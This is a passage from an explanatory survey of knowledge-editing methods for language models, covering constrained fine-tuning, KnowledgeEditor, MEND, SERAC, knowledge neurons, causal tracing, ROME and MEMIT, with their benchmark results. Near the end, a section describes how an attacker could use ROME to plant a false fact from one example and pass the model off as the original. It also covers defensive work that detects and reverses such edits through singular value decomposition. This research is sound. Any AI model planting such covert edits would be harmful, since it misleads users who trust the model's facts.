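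Zhu and colleagues found that the best block to edit depended on how many facts they changed and whether they first fine-tuned the model on factual questions. With that fine-tuning, the last block worked best for 32 facts, but the first block worked best as the number of facts grew. Without it, the first block was best even for 32 facts. They assumed from the start that each fact was spread over many weights.

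They also tested a model called Facts as Experts, which combines a transformer with a table of triples. Changing the table alone gave only 46.88% accuracy on the changed facts, because the transformer had also learned the old facts in its weights. Fine-tuning the weights that connect the table to the output raised this to 75% but lowered accuracy on other facts by three points. BERT-Large, which has no table, had similar gains and losses.

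### Training for editability

An alternative is to learn from practice edits. Sinitsin and colleagues trained a model so that ordinary gradient descent could later correct it with little damage. An edit consists of at most ten gradient steps, stopping as soon as the model gives the desired answer. During training, the program makes a trial edit on each batch and then adjusts the original weights to reduce

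*L*_base + *c*_edit *L*_edit + *c*_loc *L*_loc

The first term is the ordinary training loss, the second penalizes trial edits that fail, and the third penalizes changes to predictions on other inputs, with two constants setting the balance among them. The edit is a series of differentiable calculations, so gradient descent can work backwards through it to find starting weights that respond well to editing.

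Editing an ordinary image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 changed its overall error rate by an average of 1.77 percentage points, even with the best choice of optimizer and layers. With the special training, the average change was 0.86 points, and the classifier was about as accurate before any edits as the ordinary one. In a German-to-English translation model, the special training cut the damage that edits did to translation quality by more than half. But it took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, and it changes the model before anyone has found a mistake to correct.

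De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, left the original model alone and trained a separate network to edit it. Their KnowledgeEditor is a hypernetwork, a network whose output is a set of weights, or changes to weights, for another network. It reads the question, the current answer and the desired answer, and also receives the gradient that fine-tuning would use. For each weight matrix it produces the change

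Δ*W* = *g* (*A* ⊙ ∇*L* + *B*)

where ∇*L* is the gradient, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and *g* is a number between 0 and 1 that can leave the matrix almost unchanged. *A* rescales each entry of the gradient and *B* adds a correction. To save memory, the editor builds both *A* and *B* from pairs of vectors.

The training rewards changes that produce the new answer, while requiring the model's probabilities for other questions to stay almost the same. This differs from Zhu's constraint, which limits the change in the weights. De Cao and colleagues compared the two on BART, a model with 139 million parameters that they had trained to answer factual questions:

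| | New answer given | Other answers kept | New answer on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100.0% | 67.6% | 98.8% |
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 98.7% | 91.4% | 93.6% |
| Zhu's constraint, all layers | 80.7% | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Hypernetwork, weights limited | 99.1% | 46.7% | 99.2% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 94.7% | 98.7% | 92.1% |

The last two rows use the same hypernetwork with different constraints. Limiting the size of the weight change allowed more than half of the other answers to change, whereas limiting the change in the outputs preserved nearly all of them. Even a small change to the weights can evidently have large effects. Fine-tuning only the first layer was fairly competitive here, but on a fact-checking task the new answer carried over to 42% of paraphrases, compared with 83% for KnowledgeEditor.

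### MEND: editing through two vectors

In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) tried KnowledgeEditor on four much larger models, with 2.7 to 11 billion parameters, and at most 4% of its edits succeeded. Their own editor, MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition), also learns to transform the fine-tuning gradient, but takes advantage of the gradient's simple structure.

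Suppose a layer multiplies its input *u* by a matrix *W* to get *z* = *Wu*. Changing the entry in row *i* and column *j* of *W* affects only *z*ᵢ, in proportion to *u*ⱼ. If δ records how the loss changes with each entry of *z*, the gradient for that entry of *W* is therefore δᵢ*u*ⱼ. The whole gradient is the product of one column and one row:

∇*L* = δ*u*ᵀ

For a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, the gradient has 100 million entries, but the two vectors contain only 20,000 numbers between them. A single linear layer that read the full gradient and returned even a rank-one change would need two trillion parameters. MEND uses a small network that takes *u* and δ and returns altered versions of them, *ũ* and δ̃. The edited matrix is

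*W*₁ = *W* − αδ̃*ũ*ᵀ

where α is a step size that MEND also learns. For a text of several tokens, it adds up one such product per token.

If the layer is viewed as an associative memory, *u* is the key, and an ordinary gradient step on one token is a rank-one update that changes the value for that key. Without the *C*⁻¹ correction of the 2020 rewriting method, the update also changes the values returned for keys that overlap with *u*. MEND has no formula for this correction, so it must learn a suitable one from practice edits.

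For each practice edit, the program temporarily changes the model and measures how badly the edited model does on a paraphrase and how much its predictions change on a randomly chosen, unrelated input. Gradient descent on these two losses then adjusts the editor, leaving the original model as it was. At the start of training, MEND returns its two vectors unchanged, so it begins as ordinary fine-tuning and improves from there. When MEND started from random weights instead, success on a small GPT-2 model fell from 86% to 27%.

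MEND's results on larger models varied with the task. For GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, each edit was meant to make the model continue a Wikipedia passage with ten particular tokens. MEND succeeded 88% of the time and fine-tuning 80%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 0.031 with MEND and by 0.125 with fine-tuning. On factual questions put to T5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, MEND did only slightly better than fine-tuning, with a success rate of 89% compared with 87%, and neither method measurably damaged the model. Mitchell and colleagues could edit models of this size on a single graphics card.

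Making several edits at once was harder. MEND adds up the separate changes, and its success rate in BART fell from 98% for one edit to 89% for 25 and 67% for 125. The success rate of Sinitsin and colleagues' method fell much faster, to 11% for 125 edits.

MEND could also change more than intended. After it changed the president of Mexico to Andrés Manuel López Obrador in a small T5 model, the model also named him as the vice president. Mitchell and colleagues attributed this to the random inputs used in training, which were seldom close enough to the edited fact to train the editor to limit its changes. The usual paraphrase tests also did not check whether a model that named Boris Johnson as prime minister had stopped identifying him as a private citizen.

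MEND and KnowledgeEditor were later compared with ROME on new tests. Researchers have continued to develop learned editors, including some that do not change weights. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) trains a small network to replace a model's internal representation of an entity as the model runs. For Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, that network takes up 64 megabytes regardless of the number of edits.

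### Storing edits outside the model

The simplest way to correct a model is to keep a list of questions and answers that override its output. Sinitsin and colleagues rejected such a lookup table because it fails when someone rephrases a question. The MEND team returned to the idea in 2022 with SERAC, described in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*.

SERAC stores each edit as text and adds two trained networks. The first, a scope classifier, compares a new input with the stored edits and estimates whether any applies. If none does, the original model answers as usual. If one does, SERAC passes the input and the edit to the second network, a smaller language model, which gives an answer that follows the edit. For example, if the stored edit names a new prime minister, a question about "the UK PM" should go to the smaller model, while a question about Messi's team should go to the original.

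This arrangement protects unrelated answers well, since the original model still produces them. Its mistakes come from the scope classifier, which can miss a relevant question or apply an edit too widely, and from the smaller model, which must infer what the edit implies. SERAC also falls outside a strict definition of model editing, because it changes neither the weights nor the activations of the original network. That network would still give the old answer if run alone. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) classifies external and partly external memories as a separate family of editors, designed for many updates over a long period.

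### MLP layers as key-value memories

None of these editors depends on knowing how a transformer recalls a fact. Geva and colleagues studied that question directly, without trying to edit anything. In their key-value description of an MLP layer, a hidden unit's key is its row of weights in the first matrix, and its value is its column in the second. For an input *x*, the layer computes

MLP(*x*) = Σᵢ *f*(*x* · *k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ

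where *f* is the layer's nonlinear function. The better the input matches a unit's key, the more of that unit's value the layer adds to its output.

To find out what the keys matched, researchers picked ten units at random from each layer of a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each of these 160 units, they found the 25 pieces of text that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every unit and 3.6 on average. The texts for units in the lower layers often ended with the same word, while those for units in the upper layers were more likely to share a subject, such as television programmes.

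The evidence about values was weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether the top token matched the one that followed the text that most activated the unit. The two almost never matched in the lower layers, and the match rate rose to about 3.5% in the upper layers. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but too low to treat a typical unit's value as a prediction of the next word. Hundreds of units are active at once, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's combined prediction differed from every individual unit's top prediction.

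These results support describing an MLP layer as a memory, but they do not show that one unit stores one fact. People reading 25 texts can also find patterns that have little to do with a unit's function. Geva and colleagues had shown which texts activated the units, but not how changing the units would affect a particular fact.

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (preprint 2021, published 2022), Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for individual hidden units, or neurons, in BERT's MLP layers that helped it recall a given fact. Their data expressed each fact as several differently worded sentences with the answer missing.

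They too used integrated gradients, but applied the method to a neuron's activity instead of to a picture. For a neuron whose normal activity is *w*, the score is

score = *w* ∫₀¹ (∂*P*(α*w*)/∂*w*) dα

where *P*(α*w*) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron is held at a fraction α of its normal activity. A neuron scores highly if raising its activity from zero to normal makes the correct answer much more likely. They kept the highest-scoring neurons for each sentence and then discarded any that did not recur across most of the wordings, since those might respond to a particular phrase and not to the fact. About four neurons per fact remained, mostly in the top layers.

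Setting these neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for their high activity had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the first group contributes to recall. But setting that group to zero left most of the original probability in place, so the rest of the network must also contribute.

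Suppressing and amplifying neurons are activation edits. To change a fact permanently, Dai and colleagues edited the neurons' values in the second MLP matrix, subtracting the vector for the old answer and adding a multiple of the vector for the new one. BERT then gave the new answer in only about 34% of cases. The same edit to random neurons never worked, so the location mattered. Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that this method needs many examples of the fact, while MEND needs just one. Later work disputed whether such neurons represent facts at all.

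### Assumptions about location

SERAC relies on no assumption about where a model stores a fact. KnowledgeEditor relies on very little, because it can change any weight matrix and learns which ones to use. MEND usually edits only the MLP layers of the last few blocks, a restriction its designers chose for practical reasons. Dai and colleagues made the much stronger assumption that a handful of neurons carried enough of a fact to make it editable.

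Successful edits changed different parts of the models. De Cao and colleagues found that KnowledgeEditor concentrated its changes in the bottom layer of BART, mostly in the matrices that determine where attention goes. This surprised them, and they suggested using such an editor to probe how models encode facts. Mitchell and colleagues, by contrast, found that editing MLP weights worked consistently better than editing attention weights in large models, and the neurons that Dai and colleagues selected were mostly near the top of BERT. These results do not strictly contradict each other, because the models and tasks differed. But a learned editor is trained to find any change that produces the right outputs, so it could redirect attention away from a stored fact instead of rewriting the fact.

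## Locating and rewriting a fact in GPT, 2022

Meng and colleagues first looked for the internal states that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) uses to recall a fact, instead of training an editor and then seeing which weights it changed. They then edited the model where they found those states, using the rank-one update from the image generators.

### Causal tracing

Their search method, causal tracing, identifies information that a model uses, which is only a small part of the information it contains. In a lecture on the method, Bau (2026) said that anyone who looks inside a large network for information about its input will almost always find some. To learn whether the network uses a piece of that information, you have to change it and see whether the output changes.

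Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". Causal tracing needs three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the program saves all its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer identify the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
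3. In the restored run, the program adds the noise again but replaces one internal state, at one layer and one token, with the state it saved from the clean run. The rest of the calculation continues from there as usual.

The program repeats the restored run for every layer and token. Wherever "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored state must carry information that the model uses to find the answer. Two differences between the runs measure this:

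total effect = *P*(clean) − *P*(corrupted)

indirect effect of a state = *P*(restored) − *P*(corrupted)

where *P* is the probability of the correct answer. If noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 30% to 5%, and restoring one state brought it back to 20%, the total effect would be 25 percentage points and the indirect effect of that state would be 15.

According to Bau, the terms "clean" and "corrupted" are based on an analogy with medical experiments, in which researchers give sick patients something that healthy patients have and see whether it cures them. The corrupted run can use an ordinary sentence about someone else instead of noise, in which case Bau sometimes prefers the terms "source" and "target". In the lecture he ran GPT-J on "Miles Davis plays the" and "Yo-Yo Ma plays the", and copied the state at "Davis" into the second sentence at "Ma". When he copied it at the first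 layer, neither "trumpet" nor "cello" was likely, as if the sentence had been about a Yo-Yo Davis. Copying it at around layer 12 or 13 switched the answer from "cello" to "trumpet". Copying it at the last layer left the answer as "cello".

According to Bau, the model needs about a dozen layers to gather its information about Miles Davis at the last token of the name. Some layers later, it passes that information to the end of the prompt, and a change at the name then comes too late. This was a single example, but it illustrates the pattern Meng and colleagues had found in 2022.

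### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly. It repeated each trace with ten different samples of noise, which had three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors. On average, the noise reduced the probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, a drop the paper reports as an average total effect of 18.6%.

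Restoring single states had strong effects in two regions. One was in the last layers at the final token of the prompt. That was no surprise, because the model reads off its prediction there. The other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, well before the model has to produce an answer. The average indirect effect there peaked at 8.7%, at layer 15, so restoring one vector undid nearly half the effect of the noise. (They number the layers from 0 to 47.)

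The state at each token is a running sum of attention and MLP contributions, so Meng and colleagues also restored the two kinds separately. They restored ten neighbouring layers at once because restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer generally did almost nothing, which they took as a sign that the decisive information builds up over many layers. At the subject's last token, the effect peaked at 6.6% for MLP layers and 1.6% for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where restoring it around layer 32 raised the probability of the correct answer to 16.5%, a gain of about eight percentage points.

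A restored state might already contain the answer, or it might give the MLP layers above it the input they use to look it up. To separate these possibilities, Meng and colleagues restored a state while holding all later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. The middle MLP layers must therefore add something at the subject's last token that the answer depends on. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such contrast.

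The pattern was similar in two smaller versions of GPT-2, in GPT-J and in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, however, attention in the first layers mattered more than in GPT-2, and Meng and colleagues acknowledged that it might play a larger part in storing facts there. The result held when they also corrupted the token after the subject. It depended on strong noise, because noise a third as large had too little effect on the answer to trace. Integrated gradients, the attribution method that Dai and colleagues had used to find knowledge neurons, gave scattered results that did not single out the subject's last token.

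Some individual facts did not fit the pattern. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and for the maker of Windows Media Player it was "Windows". The model seemed to rely mainly on the word "Madame" to predict where Madame de Montesson had died. In another case, no part of the subject's name was decisive, and the model apparently used the word "performing" in the prompt to predict that the person played the piano. An average over 1,000 facts hides these differences, and it may combine true recall with plausible guesses based on part of a name.

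### The localized factual association hypothesis

Meng and colleagues proposed a mechanism, based on the traces, for how the model recalls a fact. As the model processes the last token of a subject, each middle MLP layer receives a vector that identifies the subject and returns a vector with some of its properties. These outputs add up, and attention in the higher layers then copies the sum to the end of the prompt, where the model turns it into a word.

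The hypothesis is that facts are stored in the MLP modules of the middle layers and that the model retrieves them at the subject's last token. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. They based this on an earlier finding by Sumu Zhao and colleagues that changing the order of BERT's layers has little effect on its behaviour.

Tracing alone does not justify editing a single layer. The traces pointed to a range of layers whose outputs build up gradually, and restoring any one MLP output had almost no effect. But if the middle layers are interchangeable, as conjectured, one of them should be able to hold an entire new fact, which later layers should process like any other. ROME tests this prediction.

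### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

ROME makes GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris by changing one matrix, the second in the MLP layer of block 18, near the centre of the region that tracing identified. It treats this matrix as a linear associative memory, and must find a key that represents the Space Needle and a value that will make the model output "Paris".

The key comes from the model itself. When GPT-2 XL reads "Space Needle", the long vector in the middle of the MLP layer at the last token is a natural choice, but it varies with the preceding words. So the program has the model write some short random texts, puts each one in front of the name, and averages the resulting vectors:

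*k*∗ = (1/*N*) Σⱼ *k*(*x*ⱼ + *s*)

Here *s* is the subject, *x*ⱼ is one of *N* random prefixes, and *k*(…) is the vector at the subject's last token. The reported settings use 20 prefixes, half five tokens long and half ten. Without prefixes, ROME's overall score in the main test fell from 89.2 to 86.1. Using more or longer prefixes made almost no difference.

Nobody knows in advance which vector would mean "in Paris", so the program searches for the value by gradient descent. It replaces the layer's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector *z* and adjusts *z* to minimize

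−log *P*_z(Paris | prompt) + *D*(*P*_z ‖ *P*)

The first term, averaged over the same random prefixes, is small when the model is likely to complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Paris". The second term compares the model's predictions for a different prompt, "Space Needle is a", with those of the unedited model. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they diverge. This penalty is meant to keep the change of location from also changing what kind of thing the Space Needle is. The search takes at most 20 steps, does not alter any weights, and ends with the vector *v*∗.

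The penalty is necessary because the key identifies only the subject. The relation, "is located in the city of", affects the edit only through the prompt that the search uses. After the edit, the layer returns the new vector whenever a prompt mentions the Space Needle, even if the question is about its height or its architect.

The last step inserts the pair with the closed-form update:

*W*₁ = *W*₀ + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ

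As in the image generators, *C* summarizes the layer's other keys, and Λ makes *k*∗ return exactly *v*∗. Meng and colleagues estimated *C* from 100,000 keys, taken from all kinds of words in Wikipedia articles, not only names. A complete edit takes about two seconds on one graphics card. KnowledgeEditor and MEND take roughly a tenth of a second, but they must first be trained for hours or days.

### From pictures to text

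The theory behind the last step comes from the work on image generators. In that work, a layer is a linear associative memory, adding an entry is a constrained least-squares problem, and the update uses the direction *C*⁻¹*k*∗. Meng and colleagues say on the project's web page that they adopted this framework and applied it to language models.

The rest had to be new, because a user cannot mark a fact in a sentence the way one can mark a horse's head in a picture. In the image editor, a person supplied the key and the value by marking pictures. ROME gets the key from the subject's name and the value from an optimization that needs only the target word. It also adds a penalty on changing what the subject is, which the earlier method lacked. ROME chooses a layer by causal tracing, whereas the earlier method involved rendering patches of features and judging whether they looked right.

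Bau brought the method from vision to language. His publication list on ML Anthology, *Bau, David*, includes the paper on rewriting classifiers, from NeurIPS 2021, and the GPT paper, from NeurIPS 2022. Kevin Meng, who shares first authorship of the GPT paper with him, had previously worked on automated fact-checking. Earlier projects listed on Meng's personal web page include a BERT-based program that picks out factual claims worth checking, which the fact-checking site ClaimBuster uses, and another that compares such claims with evidence.

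### The CounterFact dataset

Meng and colleagues first tried ROME on zsRE, a question-answering test already used to evaluate KnowledgeEditor and MEND. Each record contains a fact to insert, a paraphrase and one unrelated fact. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL answered 88.1% of the paraphrases correctly, slightly below the 90.0% it reached with a KnowledgeEditor trained specifically on zsRE. But no editor changed accuracy on the unrelated facts by more than about one percentage point, so the test could hardly distinguish edits that changed only the intended fact from edits that also damaged others. The facts in zsRE are also true, so a model may already favour the correct answer before it is edited.

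CounterFact, the dataset they built to replace it, has 21,919 records, each with a false fact to insert. The researchers drew on ParaRel, an existing collection of facts with several wordings for each relation, and swapped in an object that the model initially considers unlikely. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It also includes:

- two paraphrases of the statement, to test generalization;
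- ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, which really do have their headquarters in Ankara and should stay there;
- openings for longer texts, such as "The headquarters of Gazi University is surrounded by restaurants including", where a model that has absorbed the change should write about Glasgow without a direct question.

The neighbouring subjects make the specificity test much harder than randomly chosen facts would. They share the edited subject's relation and true object, so their keys are likely to be close to its key, and an imprecise update will affect them too.

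The main scores compare the probabilities of the new and old objects. The efficacy score is the share of edits after which the new object is more likely than the old one on the original prompt, and the paraphrase score is the same share for the paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects, the model passes if the true object is still more likely than the new one. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score reduces it sharply. These comparisons are fairly lenient, because "Glasgow" only has to be more likely than "Ankara" and doesn't have to be the model's first choice.

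Two further scores apply to the longer texts. Fluency measures how varied the pairs and triples of words are, since damaged models tend to repeat themselves. Consistency measures how closely the vocabulary resembles that of Wikipedia articles about subjects for which the new fact is true, such as institutions that really are in Glasgow.

### ROME against other editors

For GPT-2 XL, the comparison covered 7,500 records. All scores in the table are percentages except the overall score:

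| | Overall | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 30.5 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.1 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with Zhu's constraint | 66.9 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 89.2 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning carried the new fact over to most paraphrases, but also to most neighbouring facts. Limiting the size of the weight changes protected the neighbouring facts but carried the new fact over to fewer paraphrases. ROME did better than both kinds of fine-tuning on each measure, and it lowered the score for neighbouring facts by less than three points. MEND scored 57.9 overall, below either kind of fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning was even less specific in GPT-J than in GPT-2 XL, and the true answer remained more likely than the new one for only 10.3% of neighbouring facts.

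The edited models' texts are easier to judge than their scores. In one test, the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. After the edit with ROME, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie often worked with the physician Joseph Lister to diagnose diseases. It still called the physicist Robert Millikan an astronomer, a mistake it had also made before the edit. After edits with MEND or KnowledgeEditor, the model described Millikan as working in medicine too.

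Fifteen volunteers ranked such texts from ROME, constrained fine-tuning and the unedited model for 50 false facts. They found ROME's texts more consistent with the new facts than those from constrained fine-tuning, but less fluent. For example, after an edit made Shanghai the twin city of Tirana, the ROME model began a passage about the language spoken there but soon digressed into the Chinese economy. All three raters of that passage judged it the most consistent with the new fact but preferred the fine-tuned model's English. The automatic fluency score had not reflected this loss, so it is not a reliable sign that an edit has done no harm.

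These results show that ROME is a better editor than its rivals on this test, but testing the hypothesis about location also requires making the edit elsewhere. Meng and colleagues repeated the ROME edit at other layers and tokens and found that it worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, as tracing had suggested. They also fine-tuned the attention weights at layer 33, close to where attention had its strongest effect in the traces. The model could then recite that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and its other facts were mostly intact, but it almost never gave the new answer to a paraphrase. When they asked what the tower was, the model called it a symbol of France.

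The attention experiment differs from ROME in both location and method, since it uses fine-tuning instead of a calculated update. Some of its failure could therefore come from the method rather than the location. For their fine-tuning baselines, Meng and colleagues tried various layers of GPT-2 XL and kept the best, which was layer 1 for ordinary fine-tuning and layer 0 with the constraint. Both are far below the region that tracing had identified, so the best layer to edit seems to depend on the editing method. The agreement between tracing and ROME is also an average over many facts, and researchers later tested whether it holds for individual ones.

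### From "knowledge" to "associations"

The first version of the paper, from February 2022, made a bolder claim. Its title referred to factual "knowledge", and its abstract, which is still on Meng's web page, described two distinct sets of neurons, thought to correspond to "knowing an abstract fact" and "saying a concrete word". The knowing site was the MLP layers at the subject's last token, and the saying site was attention at the end of the prompt. The main support for this distinction was the experiment with attention weights, because a model that repeats a sentence but cannot paraphrase it appears to have learned only what to say.

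The published title replaces "knowledge" with "associations", and the abstract now describes localized computations instead of dividing neurons into those for "knowing" and those for "saying". The project's web page still uses that distinction to explain the work. The editing results also improved, with ROME's paraphrase score on GPT-2 XL rising from 88.6 in the first version to 96.4 in the last.

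ROME changes the vector that one layer returns for one subject, so "association" is the more accurate word for what it edits. Showing that the model knows the Space Needle is in Paris would take much more than tests on two paraphrases and ten neighbours. The model would also have to infer related facts correctly, such as which country the tower is in and which language its visitors hear in the street.

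### The limits that Meng and colleagues set

A ROME edit changes only one fact at a time, and only in one direction. It changes the model's output for prompts about the Space Needle, but changing the output for prompts that give a city and request its landmark requires a separate edit. Meng and colleagues studied only subject-relation-object facts and left open whether logical, spatial or numerical knowledge works in the same way. They also only partly understood how the value vectors represent a subject's properties.

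Another limit is that an edited model can make up details related to the new fact. After an edit gave Frankfurt as the birthplace of a man called Garth Knox, GPT-2 XL added that he had a bachelor's degree from the university there and a doctorate in philosophy from Tübingen, though nothing in the edit supported either claim. These guesses show that the change reaches related text, but they also mean that a single edit can introduce several errors. For that reason, Meng and colleagues warned against relying on such models as a source of facts.

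The penalty meant to stop an edit from changing what the subject is also sometimes fails. After GPT-2 XL was edited to name Microsoft as the developer of *Sonic Drift 2*, a video game, it generated text saying that Microsoft had used it for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. GPT-J, the larger model, was better at retaining the fact that it was a game.

### Detecting and undoing an edit

Meng and colleagues recognized that an attacker could use the same method to plant misinformation. The attacker would need only one example of the false fact and could share the edited model as if it were the original. The usual way to look for such tampering is to question the model about facts that someone may have changed, which requires a good guess about which facts to check.

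Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, looked for edits in the weights instead. They used the singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix down into rank-one pieces in order of size:

*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + σ₃*u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

where σ₁ is the largest of the numbers σ and each *u* and *v* is a vector of length one. A ROME edit is also a rank-one piece. If it is large compared with the rest of the matrix, it should turn up near the start of this sum, and deleting the first few terms should remove it.

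This is almost exactly what happened in GPT-2 XL, where the edit and the largest piece had a cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 means identical directions). Deleting that one piece brought back the original next word for 87% of edits, and deleting the largest 11 did so for 94.5%. The method was weaker on other models. With the number of deletions that worked best for each model, it recovered the original word for 80% of edits in GPT-J and in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, but for only 63% in Qwen2.5, where about a quarter of the new answers also survived. In Llama 3, the edit was spread over several of the largest pieces, and no single one resembled it closely.

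Llama 3 did about as well on six general language tests after the reversal as before it, even though deleting the largest pieces of a matrix might be expected to damage the model. Those comparisons were with the edited model, not the original.

Youssef and colleagues also recovered the new object without any prompt about the fact. They made 600 practice edits and trained the unedited weights in the same layer so that the model would output the new object when given five meaningless tokens. On edits not used in training, GPT-2 XL output the right object 99.4% of the time and Qwen2.5 did so 91.2% of the time. Accuracy was almost as high for kinds of relation absent from the practice edits. A defender who recovered "Paris" would still have to work out which landmark the attacker had moved there.

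To test whether a matrix had been edited, they deleted between 0 and 15 of its largest pieces and counted how many different continuations the model gave for each of 100 unrelated Wikipedia texts. The average was 2.46 for edited versions of GPT-J and 1.37 for the original. For Llama 3, the averages were closer, at 1.84 for edited versions and 1.36 for the original. These averages do not show how often the test would wrongly identify an unedited model as edited.

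According to Youssef and colleagues, all three results probably occur because the edit gives the new object a much higher probability than it would have in an ordinary fact. ROME searches for a value that makes "Paris" as likely as possible, whereas in training the Space Needle was one subject among a great many. An inserted fact can therefore behave like a learned one in conversation but still look quite different in the weights.

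## From one edit to thousands, and the damage that builds up, 2022 to 2026

ROME inserts one fact at a time, but a model whose training data ended a year ago may need thousands of corrections. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, ran ROME repeatedly on GPT-J, once for each new fact, and found that it worked well for about ten facts but had begun to fail by 32. MEND was already failing at six. Their own method, MEMIT, computes thousands of edits together.

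### Spreading an edit over several layers

Causal tracing had pointed to a range of MLP layers, but ROME edits only one of them. For MEMIT, Meng and colleagues traced GPT-J again, restoring states at the subject's last token with and without the MLP layers' contribution. That contribution made a large difference until about layer 8, so they edited layers 3 to 8. Each of these layers adds its output to the same running state, so six small changes can add up to ROME's one large change. They preferred small changes because Zhu and colleagues' work on constrained fine-tuning suggested that an edit does less harm when it moves the weights less.

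MEMIT first works out what the state at layer 8 should be. For each fact, it searches by gradient descent for a vector *z* that makes the model give the new object when it replaces the state *h* at the subject's last token. The six layers then have to supply the difference between them. Starting at layer 3, each layer receives the share

*r* = (*z* − *h*) ÷ (*L* − *l* + 1)

where *l* is the layer being edited and *L* is the last one, layer 8. Layer 3 therefore takes on a sixth of the gap. Changing it alters the input to every later layer, so the program runs the model again and measures the remaining gap before assigning a fifth of it to layer 4. Layer 8 takes on whatever is left.

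### The batch update

Within each layer, MEMIT has to store many new pairs without losing the old ones. Write *K*₀ and *M*₀ for the old keys and values, and *K*₁ and *M*₁ for the new ones. As in the derivation for image generators, the method assumes that training has minimized the squared error on the old pairs, which gives *W*₀*K*₀*K*₀ᵀ = *M*₀*K*₀ᵀ. ROME then requires the matrix to return its one new value exactly. MEMIT drops that requirement and minimizes the total squared error over the old and new pairs together, so the edited matrix must satisfy

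(*W*₀ + Δ)(*K*₀*K*₀ᵀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ) = *M*₀*K*₀ᵀ + *M*₁*K*₁ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the old values, and solving for Δ gives

Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The symbols have these meanings:

- Δ is the change to *W*₀, the second matrix of the MLP layer.
- *K*₁ has one column for each new fact, which is the key for its subject.
- *R* = *M*₁ − *W*₀*K*₁ is the difference between the values that the layer should return for the new keys and the values it returns now.
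- *C*₀ = *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ summarizes the old keys. Nobody has a list of the keys from training, so MEMIT estimates their average overlap from sample texts and multiplies it by a constant λ, typically 15,000. A larger λ gives the old associations more weight.

The small memory from the section on image generators shows how MEMIT differs from ROME. It held the keys (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) in the row (3, 2), and setting the second key's value to 9 changed the first key's value from 3 to 5. MEMIT's formula, with the three old keys counted once each, gives the row (3.8, 2.8) instead. The first key now returns 3.8, which is closer to its original 3, but the second returns only 6.6 instead of 9. Counting the old keys at a tenth of that weight raises the second value to about 8.5 but does more damage to the first. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats ROME and MEMIT as two versions of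 one objective, with memorization as a strict condition in ROME and one more error to minimize in MEMIT.

### Ten thousand edits at once

Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 false facts from CounterFact into GPT-J. The scores, in percent except for the overall score, have the same meaning as in the tests of ROME:

| | Overall | New fact | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.4 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
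| Fine-tuning | 67.6 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| MEND | 23.1 | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 |
| ROME, one edit at a time | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 85.8 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

ROME's scores near 50 are closer to total failure than to partial success, because each test compares the probabilities of two objects, and a model that produces nonsense will pass about half the time. MEND kept the neighbouring facts intact by changing almost nothing. Fine-tuning inserted the facts but left the model unable to produce coherent text. Its fluency score fell from 622 to 294, while MEMIT's was 620.

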